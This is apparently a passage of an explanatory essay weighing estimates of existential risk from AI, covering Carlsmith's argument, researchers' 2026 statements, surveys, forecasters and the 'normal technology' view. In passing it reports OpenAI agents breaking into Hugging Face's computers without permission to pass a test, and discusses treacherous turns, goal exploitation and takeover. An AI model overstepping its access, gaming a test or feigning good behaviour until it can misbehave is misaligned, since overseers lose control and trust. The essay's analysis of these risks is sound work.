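- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
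- **Oversight:** some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

On this analysis, AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have failed. The probability of destruction is then 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the probability is about 6 per cent. For it to fall below 1 per cent, each would need a chance of more than about 68 per cent.

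This uses the same arithmetic as Carlsmith's table, though it looks much more alarming. Carlsmith's figures imply a 48 per cent chance that people can't build the systems by 2070 or have no strong incentive to (roughly the two plateaus). They also imply a 74 per cent chance that the systems, if built, won't do severe harm by seeking power (roughly alignment), and a 60 per cent chance that people would contain any such harm (roughly oversight). The probability that all of these fail is 0.52 × 0.26 × 0.4, or 5.4 per cent, as before.

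The two methods encourage opposite errors. Giving moderate probabilities to many steps towards disaster produces a low estimate of the risk, while giving moderate probabilities to a few ways of escape produces a high one. It is worth trying both, because anyone who gets 5 per cent by one method and 60 per cent by the other has contradicted themselves somewhere.

A list of survival stories can be incomplete. If rival AI systems had a 50 per cent chance of keeping one another in check after the other four stories had failed, this fifth story would halve the risk. Their probabilities also depend on one another. Progress fast enough to rule out a technical plateau would leave less time to build oversight, while a serious accident could make a ban more likely.

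### What three researchers said in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew more than 110 million views. It also led several better-known researchers to give their opinions.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he considered the risk from current models low but was worried about future systems that could improve themselves.

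Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said there is at least a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and called this "ridiculously high". He said this in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but gave no number. Two months later he gave a number for a different question. He thinks there is a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence could be powerful enough within a year to overthrow the government, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

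People often call all of these figures "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, but they measure different things. The table adds Carlsmith's revised figure and one from MIRI's research leadership.

| | Probability | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2022) | More than 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None given |
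| Nanda | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction | None given | None given |
| Christiano | One in three | AI is able to overthrow the government | Within a year | No slowdown |
| MIRI's research leadership | More than 90% | Human extinction | None given | No aggressive policy response soon |

Hubinger is much more worried than Carlsmith was in 2022, although both put the risk at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, and a 10 per cent risk spread evenly over that time is about 1 per cent a year. Carlsmith's covers the 48 years from 2022 to 2070, which makes the same risk about 0.2 per cent a year. Hubinger's event is also narrower, because Carlsmith counts futures in which people survive without power.

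Christiano's one in three is closer to a probability for the first few steps of the chain than for the whole of it, because an AI that could overthrow a government might not try. Christiano also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The risk of catastrophe could be higher or lower than the 17 per cent obtained by multiplying one third by one half. It could be higher if the odds for each approach are much worse than even, and lower if several approaches together work better than any one of them or if a failure of control isn't permanent.

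MIRI's figure is conditional on governments failing to act. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, makes the related point that one person may give a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. If most people mean that it won't and listeners assume they mean that it can't, the listeners may give up on measures that would have worked.

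### Surveys of researchers

Individuals who speak out are not a representative sample, so surveys ought to be a better guide to what researchers believe. The largest well-known one is now old. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at about 5 per cent, or 10 per cent on one version of the question. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

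About 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts approached took part. If half of them gave a probability of 5 per cent or more, they made up only 7.5 per cent of everyone approached, and the 85 per cent who did not take part could have held almost any view. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused after reading the questions, objecting that many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted.

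AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked every respondent about such outcomes in two different ways, using four versions of the question in all, and got similar answers. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on one particular wording. It doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, since all four versions asked people to put a probability on disaster.

When Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), a British research programme, asked researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent named existential risk. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future AI, but most worried about who uses today's systems and how. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher may think existential catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance of happening and still worry more about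 how today's systems are used.

More recent surveys show concern about the risk but don't establish how large it is. In February 2026, 59 participants in a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk published their estimates of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 per cent. The participants are well informed, but many chose their careers because they already thought the risk was high.

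MIT Sloan describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the levels society normally tolerates. In a Delphi study, experts typically revise their answers after seeing those of the group. The risks they judged included deliberate misuse and the concentration of power as well as misalignment, so the category is considerably broader than the chain.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer their estimates of risk from this policy preference. A researcher might want a slowdown because of a 2 per cent chance of extinction, or because of unemployment.

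### Whether forecasters deserve trust

Professional forecasters have generally been less worried than AI researchers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events) gave about a 0.4 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 per cent.

Superforecasters' record on AI is now open to question. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

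This weakens any low estimate that relied on AI advancing slowly, but it doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong about everything else. Someone can badly misjudge how soon AI will prove theorems and still be right that people would keep it under control. Similarly, the company leaders' better record of forecasting capabilities gives them no special authority on extinction, which nobody has a record of forecasting.

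### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered the most developed alternative to this way of thinking in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI gradually and remain in control of it. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Invention can be fast, but adoption usually takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital or an army won't hand important decisions to a system until it has proved itself on less important ones. They argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions as badly as the paperclip maximiser would therefore fail long before anyone gave it real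 power. They also distinguish intelligence from power, and think society should worry more about limiting AI's power than its intelligence.

If they are right, premises 4 and 5 are improbable even if AI becomes extremely capable. Todd's findings only slightly weaken this view, because his evidence is about capability and the view is mainly about adoption.

The events of 2026 are more of a challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's computers without being given access, so they didn't have to earn anyone's trust first. A system could also pass the trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on by behaving well until it had a good opportunity to misbehave, as in a treacherous turn. And AI companies can use AI to speed up their own research without waiting for hospitals or armies to adopt it.

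But the attack also partly fits their view, since better security would have made it harder. Hall writes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts think the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

The evidence has changed since Rose Hadshar reviewed it in 2023. She found strong experimental evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals and strong theoretical reasons to expect power-seeking, but no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. She concluded that nobody could be very confident either that the risk was large or that it was absent.

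The attack on Hugging Face has narrowed that gap in the evidence. But Hadshar's conclusion still holds for the extreme power-seeking that a takeover requires, because the agents seem to have been trying only to pass a test.

### The charge that warnings help to sell AI

Some critics suspect that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because it benefits them. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could attract investors. Fear could also lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals can't, and it may draw attention away from harm AI is already causing.

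The 2026 warnings do not fit well with the explanation that they are advertising. Coxon gave up his job to make his warning, and he said that executives tend to express fear in private but soften their language in public. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind told Palisade that their concerns were sincere. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, complained that the companies exaggerate how much they need one another's cooperation before they can slow down, a criticism that an advertising campaign would be unlikely to include.

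Anthropic also planned to warn investors in its share offering documents that advanced AI could pose existential risks. This is weaker evidence, since companies list possible dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

People who warn about AI can be sincere and still be wrong. Those who work on alignment spend their days thinking about how it could fail, among colleagues who do the same, and this may skew their judgment. People who profit from AI and call the danger imaginary may also be biased. These possible biases are a reason to examine the arguments rather than take anyone's word.

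### Where the two camps part

If the two camps disagreed about values, more evidence would not bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether the disagreement is about values by using language models to break down the arguments guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Then they looked for places where optimistic and pessimistic arguments contradicted each other.

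Existential risk divided the guests more sharply than any other topic in the comparison. Of the pairs of opposing conclusions about it, 82 per cent were flatly incompatible, against 37 per cent for AI's effects on jobs and 26 per cent for its effects on human relationships. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts. Values and definitions mattered much more in the debate about relationships.

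Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects progress to be gradual and discoveries to spread quickly, so that nobody keeps a decisive lead. He also expects every attack to produce a defence, such as a personal AI assistant that filters out manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because control would require software with no faults for a century or more, and a single failure could be final.

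LeCun mostly denies that any system would gain a decisive strategic advantage. His history of attack and defence is reassuring only if people survive the first attack, and Yampolskiy doubts they would. Yampolskiy shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety. The same is true of a bridge, and what matters is the chance of failure. His point about time is stronger, because small risks add up. A 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each year comes to about 10 per cent over a century, and a 1 per cent chance to about 63 per cent.

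The study's speakers all appeared on one podcast and are not a sample of experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be their real ones. In 76 per cent of cases, the language models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker left unstated, although two people checked the results for 30 speakers. Koçak and colleagues also don't judge whether any of the arguments are sound.

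Even disagreements about facts and causes can last a long time. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had sceptics and worried experts discuss AI risk together for weeks. At the end, the median sceptic still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at about 20 per cent. Much of the evidence that would settle the disagreement, such as how a system far more capable than people behaves, won't exist until somebody builds one.

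### How much weight the numbers can bear

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past extinctions by AI to count, as an insurer counts past fires to estimate the chance of a house fire. There is also no tested theory of superintelligence like the one engineers use to calculate the chance that a rocket fails. That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters have not been able to earn trust in theirs by being right about many similar events.

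They are right that these numbers are imprecise, since the evidence is too weak to distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk must still decide whether to restrict AI, and Carlsmith points out that such decisions often amount to bets about the future, even if no one states the odds.

The numbers are more useful for working out what a person would have to believe to hold a given estimate. For the probability that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true to be 90 per cent, each would have to be about 98 per cent likely given the ones before it. The mixed results of alignment training don't justify that much confidence that alignment will fail. A low estimate takes less confidence. If the first two premises are certain and the last is 95 per cent likely, premises 3, 4 and 5 need only be about 22 per cent likely each for the total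 to be 1 per cent. A figure as low as Thorstad's requires far more confidence than that, and after 2026 it is hard to see what could justify it. The evidence leaves room for estimates from around 1 per cent to several tens of per cent.

That range is narrow enough for some decisions. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average, and a 10 per cent chance means 800 million. Either would justify spending heavily on alignment research and on outside inspection of AI companies. Whether to halt AI development for decades is harder to decide, because a halt would also lead to deaths if AI would otherwise have produced new medicines. That decision depends heavily on how large the risk is and how much a halt would reduce it. None of these estimates measures that reduction.
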